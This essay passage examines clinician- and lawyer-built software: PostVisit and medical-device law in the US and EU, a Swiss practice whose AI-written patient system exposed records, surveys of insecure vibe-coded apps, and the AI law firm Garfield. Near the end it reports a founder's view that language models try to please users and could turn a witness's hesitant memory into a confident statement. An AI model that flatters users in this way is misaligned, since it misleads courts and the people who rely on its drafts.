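Nedoszytko told ReachMD that it is essential to have a doctor in the loop who always validates the output and takes responsibility. The second part clearly meets this requirement, because a doctor makes the decision about propranolol. It is less clear how this would work for the assistant's explanations. A patient who asks at midnight whether a new tablet can cause muscle pain expects an immediate answer, and it would be unsupervised deployment if the assistant sent one before a doctor had read it.

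### Twenty years of practice

To build PostVisit, Nedoszytko spent two or three hours discussing the design with Claude Code and turning it into a list of requirements. He then told Claude Code to start and expected to wait a day or two, but it had a first version ready in 40 minutes. The program contained errors, and he spent a few more days improving it.

Anthropic's *Claude Code for Healthcare*, an invitation to an online event, presents Nedoszytko as one of the doctors who build clinical applications "without extensive coding backgrounds". But by his own account, he started writing code at 15 or 16 and has built medical software for more than 20 years, including a drug search engine and electronic records systems. His earlier product PreVisit, which asks patients about their symptoms and medicines before an appointment, has handled about 100,000 cases in Belgium, Greece and Poland.

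His case is therefore best read as evidence about how quickly software can now be built. He spent about three years of nights and hospital shifts writing one of his records systems, and he thinks it would now take a few weeks. A cardiologist who has never built software might produce an equally attractive demo in 40 minutes, but would be much less likely to know which parts to distrust. Nedoszytko dislikes the term "vibe coding" for this reason. He is happy for doctors to make small tools that way, but thinks anyone building a larger system for clinical use needs to understand how it works.

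Nedoszytko has described no test of whether PostVisit's explanations are right. Benjamin Torralbo, a winner of Anthropic's next contest, did try to measure the accuracy of his tool, which diagnoses faults in houses. Torralbo, a 20-year-old Chilean with no programming experience, compared its answers on 12 real cases with those of his father, a master carpenter, and used the results to decide what to improve. Anthropic's *Meet the winners of the Built with Opus 4.7 Claude Code hackathon* (2026) reports that the score rose from 74% to 81% after he added a file of his father's knowledge. The sample was small, and the father supplied both the knowledge and the correct answers. Still, a doctor could run a similar test in a weekend by marking the assistant's answers to questions that patients have asked.

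### What happened to PostVisit

At the end of March, Nedoszytko said in ICT&health's *Doctors can now turn ideas into working AI tools in days* (2026) that PostVisit worked very well but was still a prototype and not ready for use in a clinic. He added that professional engineers would need to review any such prototype for security, code quality and regulatory compliance. Given his experience, this advice carries more weight than it would from a company that sells engineering.

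The contest changed his career more than patient care. According to Healthcare Brew's *Q&A with Abridge's new clinician scientist*, it brought him to the attention of Abridge, an American company whose software writes up doctors' consultations, where he has worked since May. His projects there include decision support for doctors and matching patients to clinical trials. Some of the ideas in PostVisit may therefore reach patients through an established company with its own engineers and lawyers. Von Hippel's work on user innovation would predict this, since almost every clinic has the same need.

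### Privacy contracts and health records

PostVisit could not go straight from the contest to a hospital even if its code were perfect. In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA requires a clinic to have a contract with any company that handles identifiable patient data on its behalf. The contract limits what the company may do with the data and requires it to report breaches. PostVisit's operator would need such a contract with each clinic, and others with the companies that store the recordings and run the AI model. If a patient signs up without a clinic, HIPAA usually does not apply, and the patient has to rely on consumer protection law and the company's promises.

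Nedoszytko told ReachMD that the demonstration included the steps needed for HIPAA compliance, but that it was not a "production-ready program". Software can encrypt data and log who views it, but a company must be willing to sign a contract and pay if something goes wrong. European hospitals also scrutinize compliance. When Nedoszytko's hospital first tried PreVisit, its data protection officer came almost immediately to ask what the doctors were doing. Nedoszytko had prepared the legal side carefully, so the pilot could continue.

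Access to health records is a more practical obstacle. Hospitals use many different systems, and Nedoszytko considers it virtually impossible to get into most of them from outside, so PostVisit asks patients to collect their own data. This is a clever solution, but the data can be incomplete. If a patient forgets to upload a letter about a kidney problem, the assistant may call a common painkiller safe when it isn't. Doctors also tend to ignore tools that are separate from the system they already use, as Nedoszytko learned with PreVisit, so PostVisit would probably need to connect to hospital systems anyway.

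### When software becomes a medical device

Medical software may also need a regulator's approval. In American law, software for diagnosing or treating disease is normally a medical device, but Congress made an exception in 2016 for some software that supports clinical decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration issued on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month, sets out four conditions. Software must meet all of them to escape the definition of a device:

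1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart trace or continuous glucose readings.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms, a single test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing the professional's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, and so avoid relying mainly on the software.

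The third condition matters most for PostVisit because the exception covers only advice to professionals. The FDA says that software that makes recommendations to patients or their carers meets the definition of a device.

Whether PostVisit makes a recommendation depends on which function is being used. Transcribing a consultation involves no recommendation, and neither does explaining what a Mediterranean diet is after the doctor has recommended one. But the assistant would be making a recommendation if it told the patient to take less propranolol.

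The part that helps the doctor could qualify for the exception if Nedoszytko designed it to offer options, such as a lower dose or a new appointment, and to show which guideline and patient facts support each one. Under the fourth condition, the FDA also recommends that software point out missing information, which matters in a system that depends on what patients remember to upload. Urgent decisions fail this condition because the doctor has too little time to review the reasoning. So the exception could cover a message about tiredness on propranolol, but it would not cover a function meant for patients with sudden chest pain.

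Data from wearables would cause further trouble. A stream of readings from a medical sensor counts as a pattern, unlike a single blood pressure reading, which counts as medical information. Software that interprets such a pattern is a device even if only a doctor sees the result.

Software that counts as a device is legal, but the FDA oversees it, and the maker may have to show the agency evidence before selling it. The FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some functions it considers low-risk, so a modest version of the assistant might reach patients fairly easily. Nedoszytko found much less red tape in the United States than in Europe. That may be true for start-ups generally, but the American rules for an assistant that advises patients about their drugs are stricter than his description suggests.

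### The European rules and the hospital exemption

The European Union has no matching exception for software that advises professionals. One test in the European Commission's *Is your software a Medical Device?* is whether the software does more with data than store, archive or communicate it. The consultancy OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026) explains that the answer depends mostly on the purpose the maker claims for the software, and very little on how it works. A maker has a reasonable case for staying outside the rules if it describes PostVisit as a way to remember what the doctor said, but not if it promises help with side effects.

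Simmons & Simmons' *Software under the medical devices regulations* discusses Rule 11, which covers software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The rule puts such software in at least the second-lowest of four main risk classes, so the maker can't certify it without an assessment by an independent body.

| What PostVisit does | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
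| Records and transcribes the consultation | Probably not a device | Probably not a device |
| Explains what the doctor said | Probably not a device if it adds no advice | Depends on the purpose the maker claims |
| Advises the patient about side effects or doses | Device | Probably a device |
| Suggests options to the doctor | Not a device if it meets all four conditions | Probably a device |
| Interprets continuous readings from a medical sensor | Device | Probably a device |

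Article 5(5) of the EU's Medical Devices Regulation lets hospitals and other health institutions make devices for their own use without most of the usual procedure. The device must still meet the general requirements for safety and performance, and the hospital must make it under a suitable quality management system. It must also explain why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs, publish a declaration about the device, and review experience from its use. The hospital may not pass the device to another legal entity or produce it on an industrial scale.

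This exemption suits a tool that one hospital's cardiologists build for an unusual group of patients. Nedoszytko's hospital might have used the exemption to try PostVisit, provided that the hospital took charge of the software. It would not cover a doctor who writes a program and starts using it within days on their own initiative. It also would not allow Nedoszytko to offer PostVisit to other hospitals or directly to the public. The condition about equivalent products becomes harder to meet as companies release similar tools.

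These rules had already influenced what he built. Three years before the contest, he judged that any AI with a diagnostic role would face too many obstacles in Europe, so he concentrated on PreVisit, which collects information and leaves the doctor to verify it. PreVisit went into use in three countries while PostVisit stayed an idea. Patients who went home confused missed out on PostVisit's help, though nobody yet knows how many of them it would have misled.

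### What lawyers can build alone

Legal software has no close equivalent of the device test, so lawyers who build their own tools have to set more of the limits themselves. Many of them share their work on vibecode.law, a website that legal technologists Chris Bridges, Matt Pollins and Alex Baker began as a weekend project. They expected about twenty people from their network to post. Hundreds of lawyers around the world have done so, Baker said in Bar & Bench's *Good ideas no longer need a sponsor before they can exist* (2026). That number is a sign of enthusiasm, but it doesn't measure how many of the tools anyone uses for real legal work.

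Baker advises beginners to choose a problem that irritates them every week and does not involve client data, then describe what they want in plain English to a tool that immediately shows a working screen. Their first program should run on invented data, and Baker warns against using client data even with the names removed. The warning is wise because a contract for the sale of a company can identify the client by its price and date alone.

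A lawyer can learn a lot within these limits. A junior associate, for example, could build a program that compares two versions of an invented lease and show it to a partner without first asking for a budget. Baker accepts that some prototypes then need a developer's support. A sensible time to get it is when the program starts to handle real client documents, because until then a security fault would expose only invented ones, which harms nobody.

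## A Swiss medical practice that exposed its patients' records

A Swiss medical practice loaded the records of all its patients into software that an AI had written, then put the software on the internet. The developer Tobias Brunner (2026), who had visited the practice as a patient, described the case on 28 March in *An AI Vibe Coding Horror Story*.

Someone at the practice told Brunner that a video about how easily anyone can now build software with AI had given them the idea of making their own patient management system instead of using an established product. They built one with a coding agent, imported their patient data and published the result. They also added a feature that recorded appointments and sent the audio to two AI services for summaries, so nobody had to take notes by hand.

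A few days later, Brunner examined the application more closely and within 30 minutes could read and change every patient's data. Brunner told the practice immediately. The practice replied with warm thanks and said it had added a basic login and replaced some access keys. Brunner believed an AI had written the entire reply.

Letting strangers change records is arguably worse than letting them read them. A stranger could have deleted a penicillin allergy from a patient's file, and the next doctor to open the file would have had no reason to doubt that it was complete.

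### Is the story true?

Brunner's account is the only source for the story, and Brunner does not name the practice or its specialty, so nobody else can check it. When teichmann (2026) shared the post on the forum Hacker News in April, several commenters doubted it. One had worked on a medical project where colleagues vibe-coded three prototypes of a similar system, none of them nearly as bad. Another, viraptor, who also had experience of medical software, argued that no one could vibe-code the billing rules, local law and room bookings that a real practice depends on, unless the program was a minimal support tool.

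The second objection is a good reason to think the system would have served the practice badly, but people can still publish inadequate software. The first objection is stronger, but that commenter's team cared about privacy law and had studied the options, which this builder apparently had not. A third commenter described a web application that a surgeon had vibe-coded. It worked well and stored passwords properly, but it kept backups of the whole database in a folder that any visitor could download. These commenters are anonymous, so their stories are no easier to check than Brunner's. The fault Brunner describes is at least familiar, since researchers have found many AI-built applications with weak access control.

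### Access rules in the wrong place

The practice's application was a single file that connected to a database another company hosted. When a receptionist opened the page, the browser downloaded and ran the file. The file contained the rules about who could see which records.

This design was unsafe because visitors control their own browsers. Anyone could read the downloaded code, find out how it contacted the database, and send their own request that skipped the rules. According to Brunner, this took one typed command.

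In a secure design, the database itself checks every request. One common method is row-level security, a set of rules that determines who can read or change each row of a table. If a logged-in patient requests all the records, the database returns only that patient's own, and it returns nothing to a stranger. These rules apply whatever code the visitor's browser is running, but the practice's database had none.

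It is therefore uncertain whether the repairs worked. A login establishes who someone is, but separate rules must determine what that person may see. If the practice added a login to the page but left the database as it was, direct requests to it would still have succeeded. New access keys would not have helped either if the page gave them to every visitor, as it may have done with the old ones. No repair could recover data that somebody had already copied.

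### Why the builder noticed nothing

The program did everything the builder had asked for. A clinician would naturally test it by opening a patient's file, adding a note and checking that the note was still there the next day. These tests would have succeeded, because a database that is open to everyone is also open to the staff. But the program could not block people without permission, a flaw that shows only when such a person tries to get in. Even opening the page from a stranger's computer might have been reassuring, since the code in the browser would have applied its rules to anyone who used the page in the normal way.

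Joel Margolis, a security researcher who often comes across such applications, gave a similar explanation in WIRED's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Expose Corporate and Personal Data*. He said AI coding tools "do what you ask them to do" and make no extra effort to secure something unless the user asks.

Nobody outside the practice knows how accurate the AI's summaries of appointments were, or whether anyone read them before they became part of a patient's record. *AI in medical documentation*, an Innovation Sandbox for AI guide from the Canton of Zurich and the University of Zurich, warns that such systems can produce incorrect transcriptions and factual errors, and calls human oversight essential. Brunner's half-hour review was probably the code's first, and the patients' data was already online by then.

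### What Swiss law required

Brunner, who is not a lawyer, thought the practice had almost certainly broken several provisions of Swiss data protection law and possibly the rules on professional secrecy. If the facts are right, most of this assessment seems correct, even before considering whether the software was also a medical device.

The Swiss Federal Assembly's *Federal Act on Data Protection* (2020), which took effect in September 2023, applies to private practices and classes health data as sensitive. *Datenschutz in der Arztpraxis* (2026), a guide from the Swiss academy of medical sciences (SAMW) and the doctors' association (FMH), explains that the practice itself has to comply. The practice cannot pass this responsibility to the company whose AI wrote the code.

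The clearest breach is of the Act's requirement that data security match the risk. Under the Swiss Federal Council's *Ordinance on Data Protection*, only authorised people should have access to the data, and nobody should be able to alter it without authorisation. An open database meets neither requirement. The Ordinance also calls for a way to trace who entered or changed data and when. Without such a log, the practice could not have reliably found out whether a stranger had edited a record.

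The practice also stored its data on a server in the United States without a data processing agreement, according to Brunner. Swiss law lets a practice use an outside company, normally under a contract, if it checks that the company can keep the data secure. Storing data in the US is not illegal in itself. Data protection law now treats certified American companies as safe, according to the Zurich guide, which is not legally binding, while transfers to others need additional safeguards such as standard contract clauses.

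The rules on medical secrecy are stricter. Under Article 321 of the *Swiss Criminal Code*, doctors, nurses, physiotherapists and their assistants, among others, face up to three years in custody if they disclose what a patient confides in them, unless they have the patient's consent or official permission. The Zurich guide therefore recommends that practices encrypt any confidential data they send to the US and keep the key in Switzerland, so that the provider cannot read it. Brunner found all the data unencrypted, and the application sent recordings straight to the AI services. A practice can sometimes treat a provider's employees as its own assistants if they sign a confidentiality agreement and work under its direction, but the guide notes that this is often difficult to arrange with large cloud companies.

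Brunner also complained that the practice had never told its patient about any of this. The Act normally requires an organisation to inform people of who will receive their data and in which foreign countries. It makes an exception for private parties with a legal duty of confidentiality, which a doctor might try to use. The medical association's guide nevertheless tells doctors to inform patients about recipients.

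In Switzerland, recording a private conversation is an offence unless everyone involved consents, according to *When the recording of conversations is allowed and when not*, advice from the federal data protection commissioner (FDPIC). The *Swiss Criminal Code* sets a maximum sentence of one year in custody. If the practice recorded patients without their consent, it would have broken this rule however secure its software was.

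Two further duties might have limited the damage. An organisation must assess the risks in advance if its plans are likely to put people's rights at high risk, for example through large-scale use of health data. A serious assessment would have required someone to document how the system prevented unauthorised access. After a breach likely to cause a high risk, the organisation must notify the commissioner as quickly as possible, and tell the patients if they need to know in order to protect themselves. Commenters on Hacker News asked whether anyone had informed the authorities, and Brunner's post leaves this open.

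### Penalties that depend on intent

Under the Data Protection Act, a court can fine the person responsible up to 250,000 Swiss francs, but only for a wilful breach. According to the medical association's guide, this means that the person knew about the breach and intended it. Brunner thought the builder had "no idea what they had built". If so, the builder would probably escape a fine for the open database. Intent may be easier to prove for the recordings, because sending them to AI companies was a deliberate choice.

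Vibe coders build software without reading its code, so they are often unaware of its faults, and penalties for wilful breaches will do little to deter them. The commissioner's other powers matter more here because they apply whether or not anyone meant to break the law. After a report from a patient, the commissioner can investigate and can order a practice to secure its system, stop using it or delete the data. But somebody usually has to notice the fault first, and few patients could do what Brunner did.

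### A search for exposed applications

The best-known attempt to measure how often this happens is by RedAccess, an Israeli security company. Several news outlets reported its findings in May 2026. Four companies, Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify, let customers publish AI-built applications on the companies' own domains. RedAccess searched Google and Bing for those domains together with other terms and looked at the results.

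Published accounts differ on how many of the exposed items held sensitive data. RedAccess found about 380,000 publicly accessible items. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* reported that around 5,000 of them contained sensitive corporate data. WIRED described the 5,000 as applications with almost no security, of which close to 2,000 seemed to reveal private data. RedAccess's own article, a sponsored piece in The Hacker News (2026), is closer to WIRED's account. It said that roughly 5,000 looked corporate and more than 2,000 of these held sensitive data. The lower figure of about 2,000 is therefore safer to use.

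RedAccess told Axios about a hospital application with summaries of conversations between doctors and patients, and another that exposed conversations with patients at a long-term care facility for children. Axios verified several exposed applications, including one with a health company's internal list of clinical trials in the UK.

It is harder to know how much of the data was real. WIRED confirmed that several applications were still online but could not confirm that their contents were genuine. Wix, which owns Base44, said it was trivially easy to fabricate an application that appears to hold real user data, and that two of WIRED's examples looked like test sites or contained AI-generated data. But RedAccess said the apparent owners of a few dozen applications confirmed the exposure when it contacted them. RedAccess sells a product for monitoring this kind of activity, and its article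 ends by offering a free audit.

The 2,000 cases would not establish a rate even if all of them were real. They are about one in 190 of the items RedAccess found, but many of the others were probably ordinary web pages meant to be public. The search also missed applications on customers' own domains, where RedAccess's co-founder Dor Zvi expects thousands more.

More importantly for medicine, the search found pages that were open to anyone who had the address or signed in with any email address. An application like the Swiss practice's can have a working login page and still have an open database behind it, so a researcher who looked only at the page would count it as secure.

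### Are the platforms to blame?

Replit, Lovable and Base44 objected to the findings, and Netlify did not respond. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said users choose whether an application is public or private and can change the setting with one click. Lovable said that it provides the tools to build securely but that the creator is ultimately responsible for how an application is configured. Base44 said much the same and added that turning off its controls was a deliberate action. The companies complained that RedAccess had given them too little time or information to investigate.

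None of this contradicts the main finding, and WIRED noted that the companies did not deny that the applications were exposed. They are right that some pages, such as a restaurant's menu, are meant to be public. However, the researchers told Axios that some of the tools made applications public unless the user changed the setting, so users could expose an application without deliberately doing so. A one-click setting also does little to help users who do not know they have a choice.

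Zvi compares the problem to Amazon's S3 storage service, where customers including Verizon accidentally exposed large amounts of data. Many security specialists partly blamed Amazon's confusing settings. If the comparison holds, safer defaults would prevent many leaks. They would also fit Laycock's proposal that engineers build the platforms that other people use to create software. But a private page alone would not have protected the Swiss patients, because their database also needed its own access rules.

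### How secure is AI-written code?

Researchers have also tested AI-built applications for faults that a visitor would not see. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, a June 2026 study, found at least one vulnerability in 91% of the applications that were in public use. About two-thirds of the vulnerabilities were critical or high in severity. They were concentrated in three areas: broken access control, which was the Swiss practice's problem; failure to check who a user is; and injection, where an attacker types a command into something like a search box and the program runs it.

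*Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) reported similar results from an earlier and much smaller test. An AI security scanner, run on seven early-stage products of 500 to 6,000 lines of code, found weaknesses in several of them. Unsafe handling of user input, insecure file operations and exposed passwords or keys made up more than 70% of the findings. The scanner also found missing login checks.

These results suggest that the Swiss case was not an isolated one. They don't show that 91% of vibe-coded applications leak personal data, because a vulnerability may be hard to exploit or may expose nothing of value. They also don't show that AI writes worse code than people do, since professional developers publish vulnerable software too.

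Professionally built health software also leaks data. In February 2024, criminals used stolen login details to enter the systems of Change Healthcare, a large American company that processes medical claims, through a portal that did not require a second proof of identity. The breach affected well over 100 million people, far more than any home-made system in a small practice could expose. A fair comparison would need the number of breaches per patient for both kinds of software, which would be hard to get because leaks from small home-made systems may never become known.

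An established software supplier normally employs people who look for faults, and one repair protects all its customers. A practice that buys from a supplier can also hold it to a contract. A practice that builds its own system has to find and repair faults itself, and in the Swiss case one curious patient got in within half an hour. Buying a product would probably have avoided a fault this basic, although it does not guarantee security.

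Some clinicians reduce the risk by starting with only a few patients. In *Physician-Led AI Development in Primary Care*, Nassehi, a physician in Norway, describes a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms before an appointment. Nassehi vibe-coded almost all of it, ran it on a server that complied with European data protection law, and used it informally with about 20 patients before abandoning it. Any leak would have affected about 20 people instead of a practice's entire patient list, though a compliant server does not make the program on it secure.

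### Could an AI reviewer have found the fault?

The June study also tested ways to make AI-written applications safer, and nearly all of them helped. Two of the most effective were a prompting strategy that asked for software ready for real use and a security-hardened version of the harness, the software around the AI model that gives it tools and controls how it works. The prompting result may explain why the doubting commenter's prototypes were so much better than the Swiss system, since the commenter's team knew what medical software needed and could ask for it. The harness is more promising for domain experts because the company that makes the coding agent can build it in for everyone.

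Some products already include automated checks. Lovable's "Security Scan" uses language models to look for problems and can fix them automatically. But a list of detected faults does not show how many the scanner missed, and a builder who does not understand the warnings has to trust the repairs as well.

The scanner also needs access to the parts of a system where faults can occur. The access rules in the Swiss practice's file might have looked reasonable, but the decisive fault was in the settings of a database that another company hosted. A tool that checked only the file might have missed it, but trying to read the patients' records without logging in would have revealed it almost at once.

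## Garfield, an AI law firm designed by a litigator

Garfield is an English law firm that uses an AI system to recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. Unlike the Swiss practice, Garfield had professional programmers work on its code and spent eight months answering a regulator's questions before taking on clients. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors and their firms in England and Wales, announced that it had authorised Garfield, the first purely AI-based firm it had approved.

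### Debts too small for a lawyer

Philip Young, who founded Garfield with the physicist Daniel Long, spent years on large commercial disputes in the City of London. He also helped his brother-in-law, Andy King, a plumber near Sheffield whose customers sometimes did not pay. In the American Arbitration Association's *Garfield Law*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Young said that most such debtors had the money and no real complaint about the work, but were counting on a small business not having time to sue. King said in Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* that he usually wrote these debts off, and that many people know this and use it to get free labour and goods.

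Hiring a solicitor rarely makes sense for such sums, because the general English rule that the loser pays the winner's legal costs does not apply to small claims. The Lawyer Portal (2026) estimates that a solicitor charges around £2,500 to draft the claim in a disputed case of about £7,000. A plumber owed £3,000 could therefore win and keep very little. Young cites surveys that put uncollected small debts in England at between £6 billion and more than £23 billion a year. These estimates are too far apart to be a useful measurement, and some of the money is presumably owed by people who could never pay it.

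The best argument for a service like Garfield is that, for most of the claims it handles, the alternatives are to give up, struggle through the court forms alone, or ask an unregulated general chatbot. Judges also spend a lot of time on badly prepared claims from people without lawyers.

The argument applies less well to some of Garfield's users, who range from sole traders to large companies. In Legal Futures' *Lawyers using AI law firm to recover their debts*, Young said that 60% of the law firms using Garfield were chasing money owed to the firms themselves. A City firm can afford a lawyer, but it may not think a £500 debt justifies an hour of a lawyer's time.

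### From the invoice to the trial papers

The user uploads an unpaid invoice and any contract, or lets Garfield read overdue invoices from their accounting software. Garfield checks that the debt qualifies as a small claim and is not too old to enforce, and calculates the interest the user can claim. If the debtor is a company, Garfield uses its accounts in the public register to estimate whether it can pay.

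The user then chooses between a "polite chaser", which costs £2, and a formal letter before action, which costs £7.50 and meets the court's requirements for a warning before a claim. Garfield shows the user its summary of the facts and sends the letter once the user approves. The letter makes clear to the debtor that Garfield is an AI system. If the debtor replies, Garfield asks the user about any reasons the debtor gives and drafts a response.

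If the debtor still does not pay, Garfield can send a claim to the County Court through a direct data connection. From this point it charges the small fixed costs that court rules allow in such cases. What happens next depends on the debtor:

| Debtor's response to the claim | What Garfield does |
|---|---|
| Pays | Nothing more, because the claim is over |
| Does not reply | Applies for a default judgment, which needs no hearing |
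| Admits the debt but asks for more time | Helps the user respond to the request |
| Defends the claim or makes a counterclaim | Drafts a reply and helps the user through a compulsory telephone mediation, then prepares the trial papers if there is no settlement |

The trial papers include witness statements, a bundle of documents and a skeleton argument, which summarises the case for the judge. Garfield does not speak in court, so users must present their own case or hire a barrister.

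### How Young's experience shaped the design

Young chose debt claims because they involve many facts but little difficult law. Each stage has a limited number of outcomes, and written court rules determine what happens after each one. Long still found Young's first diagram of the procedure complicated.

Garfield combines language models with an expert system, the kind of program that MYCIN's developers built from doctors' rules. The expert system contains Young's knowledge of procedure and controls what the language models can do. For example, a model might read the date and amount on an invoice, but ordinary code then decides whether the claim is over £10,000 or too old. This prevents a model from inventing a time limit, but the model can still misread the date, which is one reason Garfield shows users how it has interpreted their documents. Long gives the example of an invoice with a company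 number that Garfield might mistake for the user's own.

Young avoided some of the loss of knowledge that troubled MYCIN's developers by writing much of the early code himself. Professional programmers then rewrote it to a higher standard, and Long says they are still removing lines that Young wrote in the style of a legal document. A doctor who built a prototype for engineers to replace would be doing much the same, although Young already had considerable coding experience.

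According to Long, the team spends more time testing Garfield than building it. In some tests, a language model plays a user who has a small debt to collect, or wrongly believes they do, and the team checks whether Garfield classifies the case correctly. These tests can cover many routes through the procedure with little effort, but they are less likely to reproduce the odd things real customers do, such as paying part of a bill in cash to the plumber's son.

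Garfield cannot propose case law, because language models sometimes invent cases. This restriction matters little in ordinary debt claims, which mostly depend on whether someone did the work and whether the customer paid. It would matter more if a debtor raised an unusual legal defence.

Young took the approval step from his old firm, which always sent drafts to the client first. "The facts come from the client," he said. Approval is therefore a good check on facts, but it is not advance review, because a plumber can confirm the amount of an invoice without knowing whether the letter is legally correct.

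### The SRA's conditions

Young had practised in professional discipline, so he knew the SRA's rules well and designed the software around them. The SRA looked at the product, the risks and the people involved. It authorised the firm on this basis:

- Garfield does not propose case law.
- It takes a step only when the client has approved it.
- The firm has processes for checking the quality of work, keeping client information confidential and avoiding conflicts of interest.
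- The firm watches claims more closely during the launch phase.
- Named solicitors are responsible for every output and for anything that goes wrong.
- The firm carries at least the minimum insurance that all regulated law firms need.

The last two items apply the ordinary rules for law firms to Garfield. If it missed a deadline, the client could complain about the firm and claim against its insurance. Young is the firm's compliance officer, so he answers to the SRA for how the software behaves. In 2025 he was meeting the regulator every quarter.

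Young said the SRA told him that a product working at the level of a reasonably competent human would be more than good enough. That standard is sensible, since human solicitors also make mistakes. But applying it properly would require comparing the error rates of Garfield and human solicitors on similar claims, and neither the SRA nor Garfield has published that comparison.

### How much a lawyer still reads

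At launch, Young personally checked everything Garfield produced. The Law Society Gazette pointed out in May 2025 that this could not last if the firm grew. Young planned to move to "risk-based sampling" once he was confident in the results, meaning he would read only some of the documents and choose more of them from riskier cases.

Young seems to have moved slowly. Thomas (2026), in *Future of law*, reported in April that a lawyer was still checking documents created by language models before Garfield issued them. In July, Wooff (2026), in *A Spotter's Guide to the AI Law Firm*, described Young as reviewing AI-generated content and handling escalations. On these accounts, a lawyer still reviews much of Garfield's work before it goes out, so the firm is less autonomous than "AI law firm" suggests. Neither account gives a sampling rate.

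This is possible partly because the number of claims is small. The firm started about 600 in a little over a year, or roughly ten a week, which one careful lawyer could read. Reading them all would be harder if the firm started hundreds a week.

Young told Thomas that lawyers now rarely need to change anything, and that human review may soon do more harm than good. He may be right, because a tired lawyer can make a good letter worse. But reviewers would also make few corrections if automation bias had led them to stop reading carefully. Garfield could test for this by adding known errors to some drafts, counting how many the reviewer catches, and correcting the rest before anything is sent.

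### Mazur and the conduct of litigation

In England and Wales, only authorised people can conduct litigation, which includes issuing a claim. In September 2025 the High Court ruled in *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys* that a law firm's unauthorised employee could not conduct litigation even under a solicitor's supervision. Young said in Legal IT Insider's *Garfield Law shares “£7k in 5 minutes” debt recovery* that law firms had since asked about using AI instead of these employees. But it would be strange if the law stopped an experienced paralegal from issuing a claim and let a computer do it.

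Young answered in Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur* that Garfield's technology does not conduct litigation. But according to Legal Futures' *Law Society calls for urgent SRA advice on impact of Mazur on AI*, the Law Society, which represents solicitors, thought nobody could be certain what a court would decide, because the people who drafted the 2007 Act clearly did not have AI in mind.

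The Court of Appeal's decision in *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others* (2026) strengthened Young's position in March. Pump Court Chambers' *Judgment day* explains that the court distinguished performing a task from being responsible for it. An unauthorised person may carry out litigation tasks for a solicitor who keeps responsibility and properly directs and supervises the work. By analogy, Garfield can prepare and send a claim as long as a solicitor is really in charge. But the case concerned people, and the court has not yet ruled on software.

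Akber Datoo, a member of the Law Society's council, set out the main objection in the Law Gazette. If a system chooses the next step, drafts the claim and triggers its filing, a solicitor who gives it only nominal review may be "merely absorbing responsibility for a process driven elsewhere". Young is better placed than most to avoid this, because he wrote the rules that the software follows and can change them. The objection applies much more strongly to a solicitor who buys a similar product and signs whatever it produces.

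In June the SRA revised its guidance in response to the ruling. Under the SRA's *Effective supervision*, a solicitor can direct work through a set process that refers unusual issues upwards. Checking a small sample of files may be enough for standardised, low-risk work, but the sample should include files that nobody asked the supervisor to look at. This fits Young's plan fairly well. But the guidance mostly concerns human staff, and for AI it requires "appropriate human review" without specifying how much.

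The *Mazur* rulings matter once a Garfield user decides to sue, but they hardly affect the £2 and £7.50 letters. Under the guidance, work done before a claim is unlikely to count as conducting litigation.

### Six hundred claims and one trial

Garfield said in June 2026 that users had started more than 600 claims, for about £30 to £10,000 each, and that it had recovered or resolved more than £500,000 for them, according to Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*. PYMNTS's *For $500, an AI Beat 2 Lawyers in UK Court* reports that most cases settled before a court ruled on them. One satisfied user, the transport consultancy Mayer Brown, recovered around £7,000 after a few minutes' work and a single letter costing £7.50.

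The figures show that people use the service and that some of them get paid. But "recovered or resolved" is vague, because a debt might count as resolved if the user accepted half of it or dropped the claim. The firm has not said how much its users were owed in total, how many lost or gave up, or how often a document contained a legal mistake. Even if lawyers had checked all 600 claims and found no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still plausibly be as high as one in 200 (by a standard rule of thumb, 3 ÷ 600).

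There is also no comparison group. Many debtors pay as soon as they get any formal letter, so Mayer Brown's debtor might have paid after getting a letter based on a free online template. A company with thousands of overdue invoices could test whether Garfield's letters work better than its usual reminders by sending each to a random half of its debtors.

Garfield's first trial, at Wandsworth County Court in May 2026, attracted more attention than any of these figures. Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance HR consultant, was claiming unpaid fees from a hospitality business. The debt was originally around £5,000, or about £7,000 with interest, according to The Lawyer Portal. The business counterclaimed for £1,500. Taquidir used Garfield for all the legal work before the trial, including the particulars of claim, the response to the counterclaim and four witness statements.

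Taquidir decided not to argue the case herself, so Young asked the clerks at a barristers' chambers he knew for some names. She picked Dominic Li, a junior barrister. The other side had a barrister too. After a three-hour hearing, the judge took time to consider, then awarded Taquidir the full sum and dismissed the counterclaim.

This case was harder than a typical debt claim because it depended on an oral agreement. Li had to cross-examine witnesses about what the two sides had said, and called the advocacy "a fundamentally human exercise". He also praised Garfield's papers. His praise is better evidence of their quality than the verdict, because Taquidir may have won on the papers, Li's advocacy or the facts, and the judgment is unreported. Young took it as a compliment that the judge did not comment on Garfield's involvement, but judges seldom have reason to comment on who prepared the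 papers in a small claim.

An oral agreement also means that witness statements must be drafted with more care. Long says language models try to please users even more than people do. A model could mislead a court by turning a witness's hesitant memory into a confident paragraph, which would be less obvious than a fake case. There is no sign that this happened at Wandsworth, but a lawyer reviewing the statements should check for it, preferably by talking to the witnesses.

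Taquidir paid Garfield about £400 plus disbursements. Court fees for a claim of this size are £455 to start and £345 for a hearing, whoever prepares the papers. Published accounts do not give Li's fee, which a winner normally cannot recover in a small claim. Young says the case would not have existed without Garfield. This is plausible, since Taquidir had thought recovering the money might be too stressful, expensive and slow. Young's call to the clerks was also a valuable service from an experienced litigator, and he could not make one for every user if the firm were much larger.

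### The people who receive the letters

Young argues that Garfield is good for defendants too, because they receive properly presented claims. A clear letter with the right figures is easier to answer than an angry one without them. But the figures come from the creditor, who also approves each step and has some reason to leave out a part-payment or a complaint. Neither Garfield nor a solicitor reading the draft is likely to notice such an omission.

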